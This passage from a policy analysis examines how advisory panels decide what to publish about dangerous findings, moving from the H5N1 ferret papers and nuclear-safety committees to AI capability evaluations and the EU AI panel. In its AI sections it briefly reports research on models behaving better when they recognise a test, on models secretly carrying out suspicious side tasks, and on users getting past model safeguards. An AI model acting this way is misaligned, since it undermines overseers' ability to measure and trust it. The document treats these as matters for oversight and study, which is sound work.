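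Nobody seems to have tested whether British experts speak more freely because the minutes leave out their names. The case for omitting names rests on evidence that people become more guarded when outsiders can judge them individually, and on the fact that the public loses fairly little. Readers can assess an argument without knowing who made it, provided the minutes set it out fully and record how many members agreed.

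### Choosing the narrowest restriction

Each of these bodies keeps more of its work private than its stated reasons require. NICE needs to hide prices, but it also hides the discussion in which members weigh the benefits. The Academies need privacy while they draft, but could say more afterwards about what the committee disagreed on. A panel that decides what to keep private based on a specific concern can often open more of its work to the public.

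Pressure on individual members is the hardest concern to address with a single restriction. Omitting names protects members who fear abuse or retaliation, but like a secret ballot, it also shields those with a financial interest in the outcome.

Letting ministers hear advice first requires only a short delay in publication. British committees should normally publish their advice when they give it to the government, or as soon as they reasonably can afterwards, and the government should not criticize or reject the advice before it is published. The European Medicines Agency publishes a summary of a positive opinion on the Friday after the meeting (EMA, 2021). An emergency might justify a few more days, but the panel should set the publication date in advance so that ministers cannot keep postponing it.

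The table leaves out information that is dangerous in itself, since delaying it or removing the names would not make it safe.

| Concern | Narrowest restriction that meets it | What the panel can still publish | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pressure on individuals | Leave names off arguments and votes | Membership, interests, every significant argument and the number of members on each side | Readers may identify a lone specialist, and cannot connect opinions with interests |
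| Unfinished thinking | Close the drafting sessions and keep drafts confidential | The evidence sessions, then a final report with its reasons and any dissent | Readers cannot see what the panel removed or why |
| Commercial secrets | Redact the specific figures, and close the meeting only while members discuss them | The methods, a description of the hidden data and whether the result met the threshold | Companies may label too much as confidential |
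| Ministers hearing advice first | Delay publication until a fixed date a few days later | The full advice on that date, whatever ministers decide | The advice may leak, or ministers may announce a decision before anyone else can read it |

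## How have panels handled evidence too dangerous to publish?

Leaving members' names out of a panel's minutes doesn't make a recipe for a more contagious virus any harder to follow. Delaying the release of an information hazard like this helps only if somebody uses the time to prepare a defense, such as a vaccine.

A panel cannot undo publication, so it has good reason to withhold dangerous evidence until it decides whether to release it. This is a weaker reason to withhold evidence indefinitely, because the people who would defend against a danger often need the same details as the people who would cause it.

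Secrecy also removes the best way to catch a panel's mistakes. Critics corrected the Imperial College model by using its numbers and code. A panel can't publish evidence that is an information hazard, so outsiders have to judge the panel by who took part, what test it applied and what reasons it gave. An American dispute over bird flu research in 2011 and 2012 shows how much they can learn this way.

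### Two papers on bird flu

The H5N1 bird flu virus rarely infects people, but it had killed about 60% of those known to have caught it. In 2011 two research teams reported altered versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists often use to study how flu might spread between humans. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands led one team, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin led the other. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both.

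The official statements in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) give the sequence of events:

1. In the autumn of 2011 the US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts, to review both papers before publication. Its members read them out of public view.
2. On 20 December NIH announced the board's advice. The journals should publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The health department agreed and passed this on to the researchers and the journals, who did not have to follow it.
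3. On 20 January 2012 the researchers and others in the field announced a 60-day pause in this kind of work. On 31 January the board's members explained their advice in *Science*, under their own names. They said that they had been unanimous and that the recommendation was unprecedented in the life sciences.
4. On 16 and 17 February the World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 people together in Geneva. They concluded that redaction would not work for these two papers, and preferred to see them published in full once some safety and communication questions had been dealt with.
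5. On 29 and 30 March the NSABB met in a closed session to consider revised versions. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full. On Fouchier's, it voted 12–6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions after some scientific clarifications.
6. On 20 April the director of NIH announced that he and the health secretary accepted the new advice. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in early May, and *Science* published Fouchier's later.

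### No way to share the missing details

The December advice depended on a secure way to share the withheld details with people who had a legitimate need for them, but none existed. The government promised to find one, because laboratories that monitor bird flu could use the details to look for the same mutations in wild viruses. *Science* and *Nature* agreed in principle to redact the papers on condition that it did so, according to Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published*.

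The WHO group read the full and redacted versions under tight security and then discussed how to share the redacted details with selected laboratories. Somebody would have to decide which laboratories qualified, send the details to many countries and make sure every recipient kept them secret. The group thought national and international law made this too complicated to set up quickly. Some participants also pointed out that the researchers had used well-known methods, so a knowledgeable scientist could work out what was missing.

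That last point seems the more damaging, because no system for sharing the details would have addressed it. But it applies only to people with the right skills. Redaction might still have stopped less skilled people, and the group's report gives no estimate of how many people have those skills and how many don't.

The participants included people with a stake in the answer, among them Fouchier, Kawaoka and representatives of the US institute that had paid for the research, as CIDRAP News reported in *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012). WHO had deliberately invited people with direct knowledge of the work and asked them for practical solutions instead of a wider debate. It also published the full list of participants, so outsiders could identify these interests. Paul Keim, who chaired the NSABB and attended, was reportedly disappointed by the outcome.

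The government still had no way to share the details when the NSABB met again in March. Under its formal task, the board could still recommend partial publication, but in practice this would have kept the details from the laboratories as well.

### Why the board changed its advice

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) states the test the board applied. The board supports unrestricted publication unless someone could directly misuse the information to create a significant, near-term risk to the public, or unless the risks are so great that no benefit could justify them.

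The majority thought the revised papers passed. In their view, the mutations did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets. New data on wild viruses had persuaded them that the details would help with surveillance. They also feared that other countries would stop sharing information if the United States seemed to be withholding something useful to public health.

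The six dissenters thought that Fouchier's viruses did spread through the air and appeared to be as dangerous as the original strain, so his paper could enable misuse in the near term. They also doubted the benefits, because wild viruses might evolve along other paths and looking for the laboratory mutations could distract from more important ones. They added that existing surveillance was too weak to detect a highly transmissible virus before it had spread.

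Much of this was a disagreement about what the paper showed. Other flu scientists could have helped settle it, but most could not read the paper until *Science* published it, when it was too late to withhold anything.

Outsiders also cannot easily tell what changed the board's mind. Between December and March, the researchers revised their papers, the members received a classified security briefing and unpublished data on wild viruses, and the plan to share the details privately stalled. The board mainly cited the revisions and the new data. Readers of its report cannot know whether any member who voted for publication would have voted for redaction if laboratories could still have received the details.

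The December advice still looks defensible. It delayed the papers by a few months, but it was easy to reverse because nothing had been published. If the board had approved the papers in December and regretted it in March, it could not have undone their publication. The members thought the review came too late in the process. They wanted funders to look for such dangers early in a project, before a manuscript was finished. On the first day of the March meeting, the government issued a policy to do this for federally funded research on the most dangerous pathogens.

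### A complaint about the second meeting

On 12 April Michael Osterholm, one of the six dissenters, sent a six-page letter to Amy Patterson, the NIH official responsible for science policy. Somebody leaked it to the journals' news departments, and it appeared the next day. CIDRAP News, published by the research center Osterholm directs, has the fullest accounts of the letter and Patterson's reply. *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications* (Maher) and *No attempt to steer biosecurity board's decision on bird flu studies* (660 CityNews, 2012) independently confirm the outline of the dispute.

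Osterholm wrote that NIH had chosen an agenda and speakers "designed to produce the outcome that occurred", though he did not allege a sinister motive. According to CIDRAP News' *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012), he had several specific complaints:

- The experts who discussed how easily others could repeat the experiments did the same kind of research, so the board's advice would affect their own work.
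- Nobody involved in frontline monitoring of H5N1 had tested the claim that the details would help them.
- The classified briefing was among the most incomplete he had ever heard. It ignored, for example, the chance that careless researchers would repeat the work in unsafe laboratories.

Susan Ehrlich, a retired judge who had also voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, told reporters that the letter made valid points.

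Patterson replied on 25 April. According to CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012), she denied that NIH had wanted any particular result. She said her office had sent members the draft agenda on 21 March and had found no comments from Osterholm, and that he had not suggested any other experts. She also said that an official from the Department of Agriculture and a senior WHO official had covered monitoring, and that the board's members were themselves experts whom the government had chosen for their impartiality. She could not discuss the briefing in detail, but said many members had told her it was thorough.

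Patterson is more convincing than Osterholm on procedure, since he seems to have had eight days to object to the agenda. Her answer on conflicts of interest is weaker. A board of experts in many fields may still depend on a few specialists for the most important technical question, and the people who know a dangerous technique best are usually the ones who use it. NIH was also in an awkward position because it was organizing a review of research it had paid for.

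The table shows what an outsider could learn by the end of that spring.

| Question | What outsiders could find out |
| --- | --- |
| How did the board vote? | The totals for each paper. The report named nobody, but at least two dissenters became known through the leak and the press. |
| Why did members disagree? | Both sides' reasons, in a report that came out about two weeks after the vote |
| Who advised the board? | Broad categories, such as "influenza experts" and "security experts", plus what the two letters revealed |
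| Was the security briefing adequate? | Two opposite opinions from people who had heard it or organized the meeting |
| Could someone misuse Fouchier's results directly? | Nothing they could test before publication |

Some of this secrecy had little to do with the hazard. Naming the speakers and their interests, or showing how each member voted in the 12–6 decision, would not have helped anyone make a virus. WHO had published its own list of speakers and interests in February. Members may have wanted anonymity so they could speak candidly or avoid pressure, but those reasons are no stronger when the paper under review is dangerous.

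The report's release was also a problem. CTV News' *U.S. board urge limits on data in Dutch bird flu study* quotes several members who did not know the report was about to be released and had not approved its final wording. The public could not see the meeting, so the report was its main source for the members' views, but some members had not checked it.

Osterholm's leaked letter also disclosed a detail from the closed meeting, that Fouchier had a further, unpublished result on how the virus could spread between ferrets. The letter gave no recipe, but it shows the risk of leaving a dissatisfied member with no safe place to complain. An official with the right clearance and no stake in the research could have heard the complaint and kept the detail confidential.

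### Closing part of a meeting at the nuclear regulator

The NSABB improvised because its case was unprecedented, but the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) routinely handles sensitive material. The ACRS advises the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission on reactor hazards. Its full committee follows the Federal Advisory Committee Act, so its meetings are normally open. It can close part of a meeting to discuss classified material, companies' secrets or "safeguards information", which is unclassified but sensitive detail about how nuclear sites and materials are protected.

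Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS); ACRS Procedures for Meetings* (2025), the published agenda marks the closed parts of a meeting. The Federal Register's *682nd Meeting of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS)* (2020), a typical example, announced six weeks ahead that on 3 February 2021 the committee would open with five minutes of public remarks and then meet the Navy in private from 9:35 to 11:00. It cited classified information as the legal ground for closing the session. Readers therefore knew what the government would have to prove if someone challenged the closure, though they learned nothing about what the Navy had to say.

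The committee also reports on its closed sessions afterwards. *Report on Closed Portions of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* (Hackett, 2013) lists all four that the full committee had held since October 2012, on subjects such as emergency cooling and cybersecurity. They lasted 4.8 hours in total. The list is public, but it gives two legal grounds for closure, safeguards information and companies' secrets, without matching them to individual sessions. A reader can only guess that the cybersecurity session, the shortest at 0.3 hours, was the one closed for security reasons.

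The committee publishes transcripts of certain open portions of its meetings, and its minutes are available after three months. Its reports to the Commission become part of the public record. An outsider can read the advice and much of the discussion behind it, and see where the record has gaps.

For companies' secrets, the committee has a form of the controlled access that the NSABB lacked. Anyone who has signed an agreement giving them access to the information can attend the closed part of the meeting, once officials have confirmed that the agreement covers the subject. This works because each secret has an owner who can decide whom to trust. Nobody had that role for the bird flu details, which laboratories in many countries needed.

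### How strict is the test?

Emails in Gibson, Yerokun and colleagues' *SOARCA request to close the June 21st subcommittee mtg. to the public* (2010) show the Commission's staff asking to close a meeting about a draft study of severe reactor accidents. Their reason was not security, but a request on security grounds would have to fall under one of the same legal exceptions.

On 29 April 2010 Scott Elkins asked for a closed session because the draft was unfinished and might confuse the public. The next day Hossein Nourbakhsh, who worked for the committee, replied that this was not a lawful reason, listed the reasons that were, and suggested postponing the meeting until the draft was public. On 4 May Elkins gave almost the same explanation, but now cited the ground for information whose early release would frustrate a proposed agency action. The action was publishing the draft for comment later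 that summer. The committee's executive director agreed the following morning, and the meeting was closed for the whole day.

The check made the staff commit to a specific reason, which a critic could later dispute. But the facts had hardly changed between the two requests. A list of permitted reasons gives weak protection if whoever requests a closure can pick the closest match and nobody asks whether a shorter closure would be enough.

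Some of the committee's work has also become harder to see. Until 2025 its subcommittees chose to follow most of the full committee's rules on openness, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *2025 Procedures for Meetings* (April 2025). The July version moved them to the Commission's more general policy on public meetings. Under that version, the committee will not announce meetings in which members or a subcommittee meet only the Commission's staff to discuss unfinished rules or other sensitive material. Subcommittees still announce their ordinary meetings, and only the full committee can approve advice. But an unannounced meeting limits scrutiny more than a closed session on a published agenda, because outsiders can't challenge a meeting they don't know about.

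### Who closes a session, and who checks?

The NSABB and the ACRS are both federal advisory committees, so the same statute governs when they can close a meeting. They differ much more in what they tell the public.

| Working part | NSABB, March 2012 | ACRS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who can close a session | The head of the agency it advises, in writing | The same, though in 2010 the committee's staff screened a request first |
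| Test for closing it | One of the ten legal grounds | The same |
| Who reviews the closure | A court, if someone sues | The same |
| What the public learns about the closed part | The question, the vote totals and both sides' reasons | The time, the subject and the legal ground, then a yearly list of hours |

Closing a meeting and withholding a finding require separate justifications. A panel may need privacy to examine a paper that turns out to be safe to publish, as the NSABB's majority decided in March 2012. After the discussion, the panel therefore has to justify any further secrecy, and it may still owe the public most of its conclusions even if it had good reasons to close the session.

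Review is the weakest part of both arrangements. A court can decide whether an agency had a lawful ground for closing a meeting, but usually only after the meeting, and judges are poorly placed to assess whether a mutation is dangerous or a security briefing was adequate. The agency that decides on closure may also have an interest in the result, as NIH did with research it had funded.

The two panels' disclosure practices would work well together. The ACRS gives precise notice of each closed session but reveals little about what members concluded. The NSABB explained its disagreement well, though it did not make clear to outsiders who had advised it. A panel could announce a closed session and its legal ground beforehand, name the speakers and their interests, and afterwards publish the vote with both sides' reasons, leaving out the dangerous details. If it withholds a finding, it could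 also set a date to reconsider the decision, since by then a defense may exist or the details may have become public elsewhere.

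## What can safely be published about a dangerous AI capability?

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could help someone cause serious harm, such as by breaking into computer networks or making a biological weapon. The board that reviewed the bird flu papers had two manuscripts to consider, but a panel advising on AI could face new evaluation results with every major model. It therefore needs a way to decide quickly which parts are safe to release.

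### Five outputs of a test

An evaluation produces several kinds of information, and most of the danger lies in the last two rows of this table.

| Output | What it contains | Risk of publishing it | Sensible default |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conclusion | Whether the model could meaningfully help with a particular harm | Low, though it may draw attention to the model | Publish |
| Score and uncertainty | Successes, attempts and a comparison with people | Low, but higher if it shows which steps the model helps with most | Publish |
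| Test design | The skill tested, the grading, the computing budget and any safeguards | Mostly low, except for techniques that get the most out of a model | Publish, minus those techniques |
| Test items | The questions, tasks or simulated networks | Anything from none to high, and it can spoil later tests | Publish a few redacted samples |
| Harmful outputs | Working attack code or laboratory instructions that the model wrote | High | Withhold, but let cleared reviewers see them |

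The order isn't strict. A question from a biology textbook is safer to publish than a detailed guide to getting around a model's safeguards, even though the guide might count as test design.

Publishing test items has a second drawback, known as contamination. Companies train language models on enormous amounts of web text, so a published question may end up in the next model's training data. Suppose a model could answer half of the questions on a 100-question test without having seen them. If it has memorized the answers to 30 of them, it gets those 30 right and half of the other 70, for a score of 65. The 15 extra points look like a new ability, and on a test for dangerous knowledge they could cause a false alarm.

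Contamination can also make a model look safer than it is. When a test gives a model a chance to do something forbidden, a model that recognizes the scenario from published material may behave better than it otherwise would. Models may do this even when the scenario is unpublished, according to the *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and reviews companies' claims about them.

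A harmless question can leak into training data as easily as a dangerous one, so redaction doesn't solve this problem. Testers can instead publish a few sample questions, stop using them, and keep the rest private until they retire the test.

Companies also withhold information because it would help their competitors. This can be legitimate, but it is not a safety reason, and a company could be tempted to call a trade secret a hazard because the public is more likely to accept that. A panel can ask who would benefit from reading the withheld passage. A description of how a company trains its models might be very useful to a rival but almost useless to a terrorist. If so, the company should label it as commercial, so the panel can weigh the company's interest against the public's.

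### A simulated attack on a network

On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking skills. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested it and published the results that month in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

The hardest test Mythos Preview passed was a simulated attack on a company's network. The attack had 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimated that a person would need 20 hours to finish it. The model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

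Because AISI published the number of attempts and not just a percentage, readers can work out how uncertain the result is. With three successes in ten, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65% (a 95% confidence interval). The test therefore shows that the model can do this, but not how reliably.

AISI also described the test conditions, which matter as much as the score. The testers told the model to attack and gave it access to the network. Nobody was defending the network, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems, but said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. It limited each attempt to 100 million tokens (the small chunks of text that models read and write) and expected the model to do better with a higher limit.

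The model failed a second simulation, which involved industrial control systems. AISI warned readers not to be too reassured by this, because the model got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network before it reached the industrial part.

None of this would help anyone carry out an attack. The post doesn't describe the simulated network's weaknesses or include transcripts of what the model did, though AISI refers readers to a separate paper for more on the simulation. From the post alone, readers can't check the 20-hour estimate or judge how closely the network resembles a real one.

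The numbers were still useful to outsiders. Epoch AI, a research organization, compiled the public evidence on Mythos Preview after skeptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating the model's abilities. Without independent results like AISI's, both sides would have had to rely much more on Anthropic's word.

### A trial with laboratory novices

The second case had a more reassuring result. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models help beginners with the kind of laboratory work needed to build a virus. The researchers used low-risk materials and kept the tasks separate so that they did not add up to anything dangerous.

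Researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly gave 77 of them both AI models and the internet. The other 76 had only the internet. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that normally block dangerous requests switched off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants attempted five tasks without any teaching. The main outcome was how many completed all three core tasks.

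Four people in the AI group did so (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.759). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but when the researchers counted everyone who had enrolled, none of those differences was significant either.

The paper also lets readers see how little this result rules out. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. So few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by the nonprofit that ran the trial, points out that one or two lucky participants could have changed the result. A headline saying that AI "does not help" would therefore have been wrong.

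The team registered its main outcome before the trial began and its full analysis plan before learning which participants were in which group. It released both documents and its analysis code, so readers can see what changed. For example, it lowered the threshold for success on one task after the trial had ended, but before it knew who had used AI.

Publication also lets outsiders spot discrepancies and ask about them. The paper reports that the AI group was ahead on 21 of 22 steps, while Active Site's public summary gives 16 of 17. The two documents probably count steps differently, and the discrepancy doesn't affect the main result.

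An advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security assessed the risks of publishing the paper and authorized publication. The paper names the board's members, whereas the bird flu board's report did not name the specialists it heard from. Two of the trial's funders each had one representative on the board. One of these funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that AI companies set up. The methods section describes the board's role in one sentence and gives no reasons for the board's decision.

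| | AISI on Mythos Preview | Hong and colleagues' trial |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Published | Number of steps, estimated human time, attempts and successes, computing budget, limits of the test | Tasks and success criteria, results for each group, registered plans, analysis code, names of the advisory board |
| Not released with the results | Test challenges, the network's weaknesses, transcripts of the attacks | Participants' AI chat logs, which are not on the paper's list of available data, and the board's reasons |
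| What a reader can verify | How much ten attempts can show, and whether the conclusion fits the stated limits | The main comparison, the trial's power to detect an effect, and whether the team followed its plan |
| What a reader must take on trust | The 20-hour estimate and the realism of the network | How good, or how dangerous, the models' advice was |

The trial is easier to check, partly because its tasks were standard laboratory techniques that anyone can look up. Contamination is also less of a concern when people have to carry out the test by hand.

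### Would an alarming result get the same treatment?

Hong and colleagues could publish so much partly because the result was mild. If the AI group had done five times better, the advisory board might have objected to a table showing which steps the models helped with. The board could presumably refuse publication as well as authorize it, but the team doesn't explain in the methods section what it would have released in that case.

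Some alarming results do get published, including AISI's report on Mythos Preview and *LLM novice uplift on dual use in silico biology tasks* (2026). The second found that novices with AI models were 4.16 times more accurate than a control group on biology tasks done on a computer, and that 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting potentially dangerous information despite the models' safeguards. These examples can't show how many alarming results remain private, and a strong result from a physical laboratory would probably be more sensitive than either.

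Selective release could badly distort the public record even if every published study were honest. Suppose AI models really do double novices' odds of completing the core tasks, and ten teams each run a trial like this one. If each trial has a 36% chance of detecting the effect, three or four teams would find it and the rest would not. If the teams withheld the positive results as too dangerous, the public would see only six or seven careful trials with no detected effect, and policymakers could reasonably but wrongly conclude that the danger was small.

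The bias can also exaggerate the danger. A company may want customers to know how capable its model is, and a research group may find it easier to raise money after a frightening result. If AI had no effect and 20 teams ran trials, about one would still find a statistically significant benefit by chance at the usual 5% threshold. If only that team attracted attention, the public would worry too much.

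Testers could prevent much of this by committing to release the conclusion, the score and the main features of the design whatever the result. They could still withhold test items and harmful outputs. The commitment should be public before the test starts, so that outsiders notice if no result appears. The commitment would also keep the level of detail from revealing anything. If a company publishes 20 pages when a model seems safe and one sentence when it doesn't, attackers can work out which models to try.

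### Reporting standards

Readers can judge a redacted report better if they know what a complete one should contain. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. A report gets a full point, half a point or nothing for each criterion.

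Many of the criteria call for details that would be useless to an attacker, such as the number of questions and test runs, who graded the answers, and whether the model's safeguards were on. The last detail matters because a company that tests a model only with its safeguards on can make it look less dangerous than it would be if someone bypassed them.

STREAM also asks companies to state which scores would count as evidence for or against a dangerous ability, and whether they decided this before the test. In one invented example, a score below 60% is strong evidence that the model lacks the ability, and a higher score means that more testing is needed. Setting these thresholds before the test makes it harder to explain away a bad result. Another criterion is that companies report any notable disagreements about what the results mean, which SAGE's minutes left out.

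McCaslin and colleagues suggest publishing at least one sample test item with the dangerous parts removed. Their example omits the pathogen and the laboratory steps but shows the form of the question, the approximate length of each removed passage, and the question's difficulty relative to the others. Readers can see that the test requires detailed expert knowledge without learning any of it.

If a company leaves out sensitive information that a criterion calls for, it can still get credit by giving the information to an independent body, such as AISI, and including a statement from that body in the report. This is a good compromise, but the standard lets companies leave out information to protect proprietary methods as well as to avoid security risks. It would be better to make them state which reason applies.

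A high score on STREAM shows only that a company reported its test clearly. The test could still be poor, and a model with a perfect report could still be dangerous. STREAM covers question-and-answer tests and similar benchmarks, so a trial like Hong and colleagues' would need additional criteria.

### Reviewers who read the full text

Another way to make a redacted claim credible is to let outsiders read the unredacted version and comment publicly on what is missing. Anthropic did this in October 2025 with *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, which covers the risk that a model's own unwanted actions contribute to a later catastrophe. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged this risk to be very low but not negligible, and Anthropic released their report with an internal review and one by METR.

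METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assesses the redactions on four points:

1. How much did Anthropic remove, and what kind of information was it?
2. Are the reasons it gave publicly the real ones?
3. Do the redactions strike a fair balance between the company's interests and the public's?
4. Did any of the hidden material affect METR's disagreements with the report?

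METR found the redactions small, clearly marked and justified, but it objected that Anthropic had removed details of how it ruled out a dramatic difference in ability between two of its models. METR thought readers needed at least a summary. Anthropic then added a note that it had shared an estimate with METR, but it did not publish the estimate.

In March 2026 METR reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, which had five redactions. Anthropic had labeled four of them as protecting intellectual property and one as a matter of public safety. METR found that one of the four contained no intellectual property, though it was commercially sensitive, and that the public safety label should also have mentioned Anthropic's own security. It thought Anthropic could have published part of one redacted passage with little downside. These corrections are minor and give no sign that Anthropic was passing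 off trade secrets as hazards, but only someone who had read the redacted text could have established that.

A review of redactions covers only what the company wrote down and then removed. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions from METR in private, and METR did not assess whether the report should have included those answers. Some of them were important. For instance, Anthropic told METR that one of its experiments, on whether the model could secretly carry out suspicious side tasks, had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability. The public learned this from METR's review. A panel should therefore ask reviewers what they learned that the report omits, as well as what was redacted.

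Reviewers can also disagree with a company's reasoning while accepting its conclusion. In its wider risk report of February 2026, Anthropic considered whether its models could automate research and development in ways that led to catastrophe. METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but found the report's evidence inadequate to show it. METR based its agreement partly on evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests. Reporting only that an independent reviewer agreed would have hidden METR's criticism of the evidence and its different grounds for agreeing.

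These reviews depend heavily on the company's cooperation. Anthropic described the 2025 report as practice for possible future obligations, and *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi's commentary on the company's later policy, quotes only a commitment to "work towards a practice of" public external review. METR's website lists two later reviews, dated 20 October and 5 November, of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR also wrote its own assessment of risks at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and stated that, except where noted, it had left out nothing important to its conclusions.

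A reviewer's report may also need to be checked before publication. Sato, who works at METR, listed several things missing from one of its reports after a pre-publication review, including longer extracts from a model's reasoning. He said none of the cuts affected METR's conclusions or tone, and that METR had not meant the report as formal oversight. If a report is meant as formal oversight, it seems wrong for the company under review to have the final say over the reviewer's text.

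The pool of reviewers is small too. Luca Righetti is the corresponding author on the STREAM standard and was also a senior author on the laboratory trial, where he listed METR as his affiliation. A panel that consulted all three sources might overestimate how many independent opinions it had, though this overlap is not evidence of bias.

### Releasing the details later

Some information becomes safer to publish with time. Testers can usually describe how a model found a software weakness once the company has fixed it and its customers have installed the update. When a test has become too easy to be useful, contamination no longer matters, so testers can publish the harmless questions for others to check. Delaying publication is much less useful in biology, because instructions for making a weapon may stay dangerous for decades.

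AI capabilities advance so quickly that an estimate can be out of date by the time it is published. In February 2026 AISI estimated internally that the length of the hacking tasks AI models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, down from its estimate of eight months the previous November. It published the new figure in May. At that rate, the length of the tasks would have grown by more than half in those three months, and by then two newer models had exceeded the trend. An estimate like this gives an attacker very little help, so there should be a good reason for withholding it.

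Good studies are slow even when nobody delays them. Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025 and published it the following February. One of them, writing for METR (2026), noted that four new frontier models had come out while the trial was running. He proposed running such trials about twice a year to check the faster tests that companies use for each release. If a panel then spent another six months deciding whether to publish, the results would be out of date by the time they were released.

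### How much more, or less, should testers publish?

One reason to publish more is that the tests are new and often flawed. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, describe a survey of 77 forecasters and specialists who predicted the trial's results. According to the trial paper, respondents expected 27% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, about five times the actual figure. If experts can be this far off, governments shouldn't rely on a few insiders to interpret secret results. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) notes that several developers already share many details with government institutes, and argues that publishing more would let a wider range of experts suggest improvements.

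Defenders need the results as well. AISI used its report on Mythos Preview to urge organizations to install security updates and control access to their systems. Organizations were more likely to listen after seeing what the model could do.

Supporters of more restriction can point out that details which seem harmless individually could together save an attacker weeks of experimenting. A report might name the most capable model, the tasks it is best at, the computing budget it needs and the prompts that worked. STREAM asks companies to describe how they got the best performance out of a model. Readers need that information to judge a low score, but an attacker would want it too. This is probably the hardest conflict between checking a test and keeping it safe.

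Sharing secrets with outside reviewers also increases the risk of theft, because each additional reviewer is another place to steal them from. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key it used to access public models and had later probed its systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

These concerns justify withholding test items, harmful outputs and the most effective prompting techniques, but hardly a conclusion or a score, such as three successes in ten attempts. The timing of publication matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Outsiders need to see the conclusion and the score before such a model is released, because afterwards the company can't take it back or reliably add safeguards.

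## What do the rules of today's AI panels open and close?

On 1 June 2026 the European Commission appointed 60 experts to a scientific panel on AI, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The panel advises the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the EU's AI Act, on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and run popular chatbots. Its strongest tool is the qualified alert, a formal warning to the AI Office that a particular model may be dangerous.

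The rules make the members' names and interests public, but they leave open whether anyone outside the Commission will ever see an alert.

### Who can start an alert, and on what evidence?

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the detailed procedure. Members can start preparing an alert at any time on their own initiative, without the AI Office's permission. This gives them more freedom than SAGE had when it waited for the government's questions.

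The European Commission's *Article 90*, an online copy of that part of the Act, gives two grounds for an alert. The panel must have reason to suspect either that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or that it meets the conditions for the Act's stricter rules on models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model meets those conditions if its training took more than 10^25 basic arithmetic operations, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). The panel can therefore issue an alert about how to classify a model without claiming that the model has done anything alarming.

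Members can rely on published research or on information they gather themselves. If at least three of them ask, the chair may also arrange a hearing with outsiders. The secretariat must publish who took part and what the hearing concluded, so a hearing on a model's biological abilities could reveal the panel's concern before it votes.

The member who leads a task, called the rapporteur, can also request a company's own documents on the panel's behalf. At least a third of the members (20 of 60) must authorize the request, and the AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether it is necessary and proportionate. If the company provides the documents, only the rapporteur and two colleagues may read them, and only for a limited time.

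Letting three members read company documents is an improvement on the board that reviewed the bird flu papers, which had no secure way to share details. But an alert needs 31 votes, so if it is based on company documents, at least 28 of the members who vote for it will not have read them. The rules don't specify how much the three readers may tell the others.

The Commission, or the secretariat that two of its departments run, also appoints the rapporteur. So members who start an alert themselves seem to need the Commission's cooperation before they can ask for a company's documents.

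### From the vote to the AI Office's decision

Once members have a draft, it goes through five steps:

1. At least a simple majority of all members must approve it. As on the European medicines committee, members who don't vote in effect count against the proposal.
2. The alert must name a contact at the company, describe the facts and give the panel's reasons. It doesn't have to include the vote or any dissent.
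3. The panel sends it to the AI Office through a secure interface, which also allows for corrections and withdrawals.
4. The AI Office has two weeks to process it. If it asks for more information, the alert doesn't count as complete until the panel has answered, so this step can take longer.
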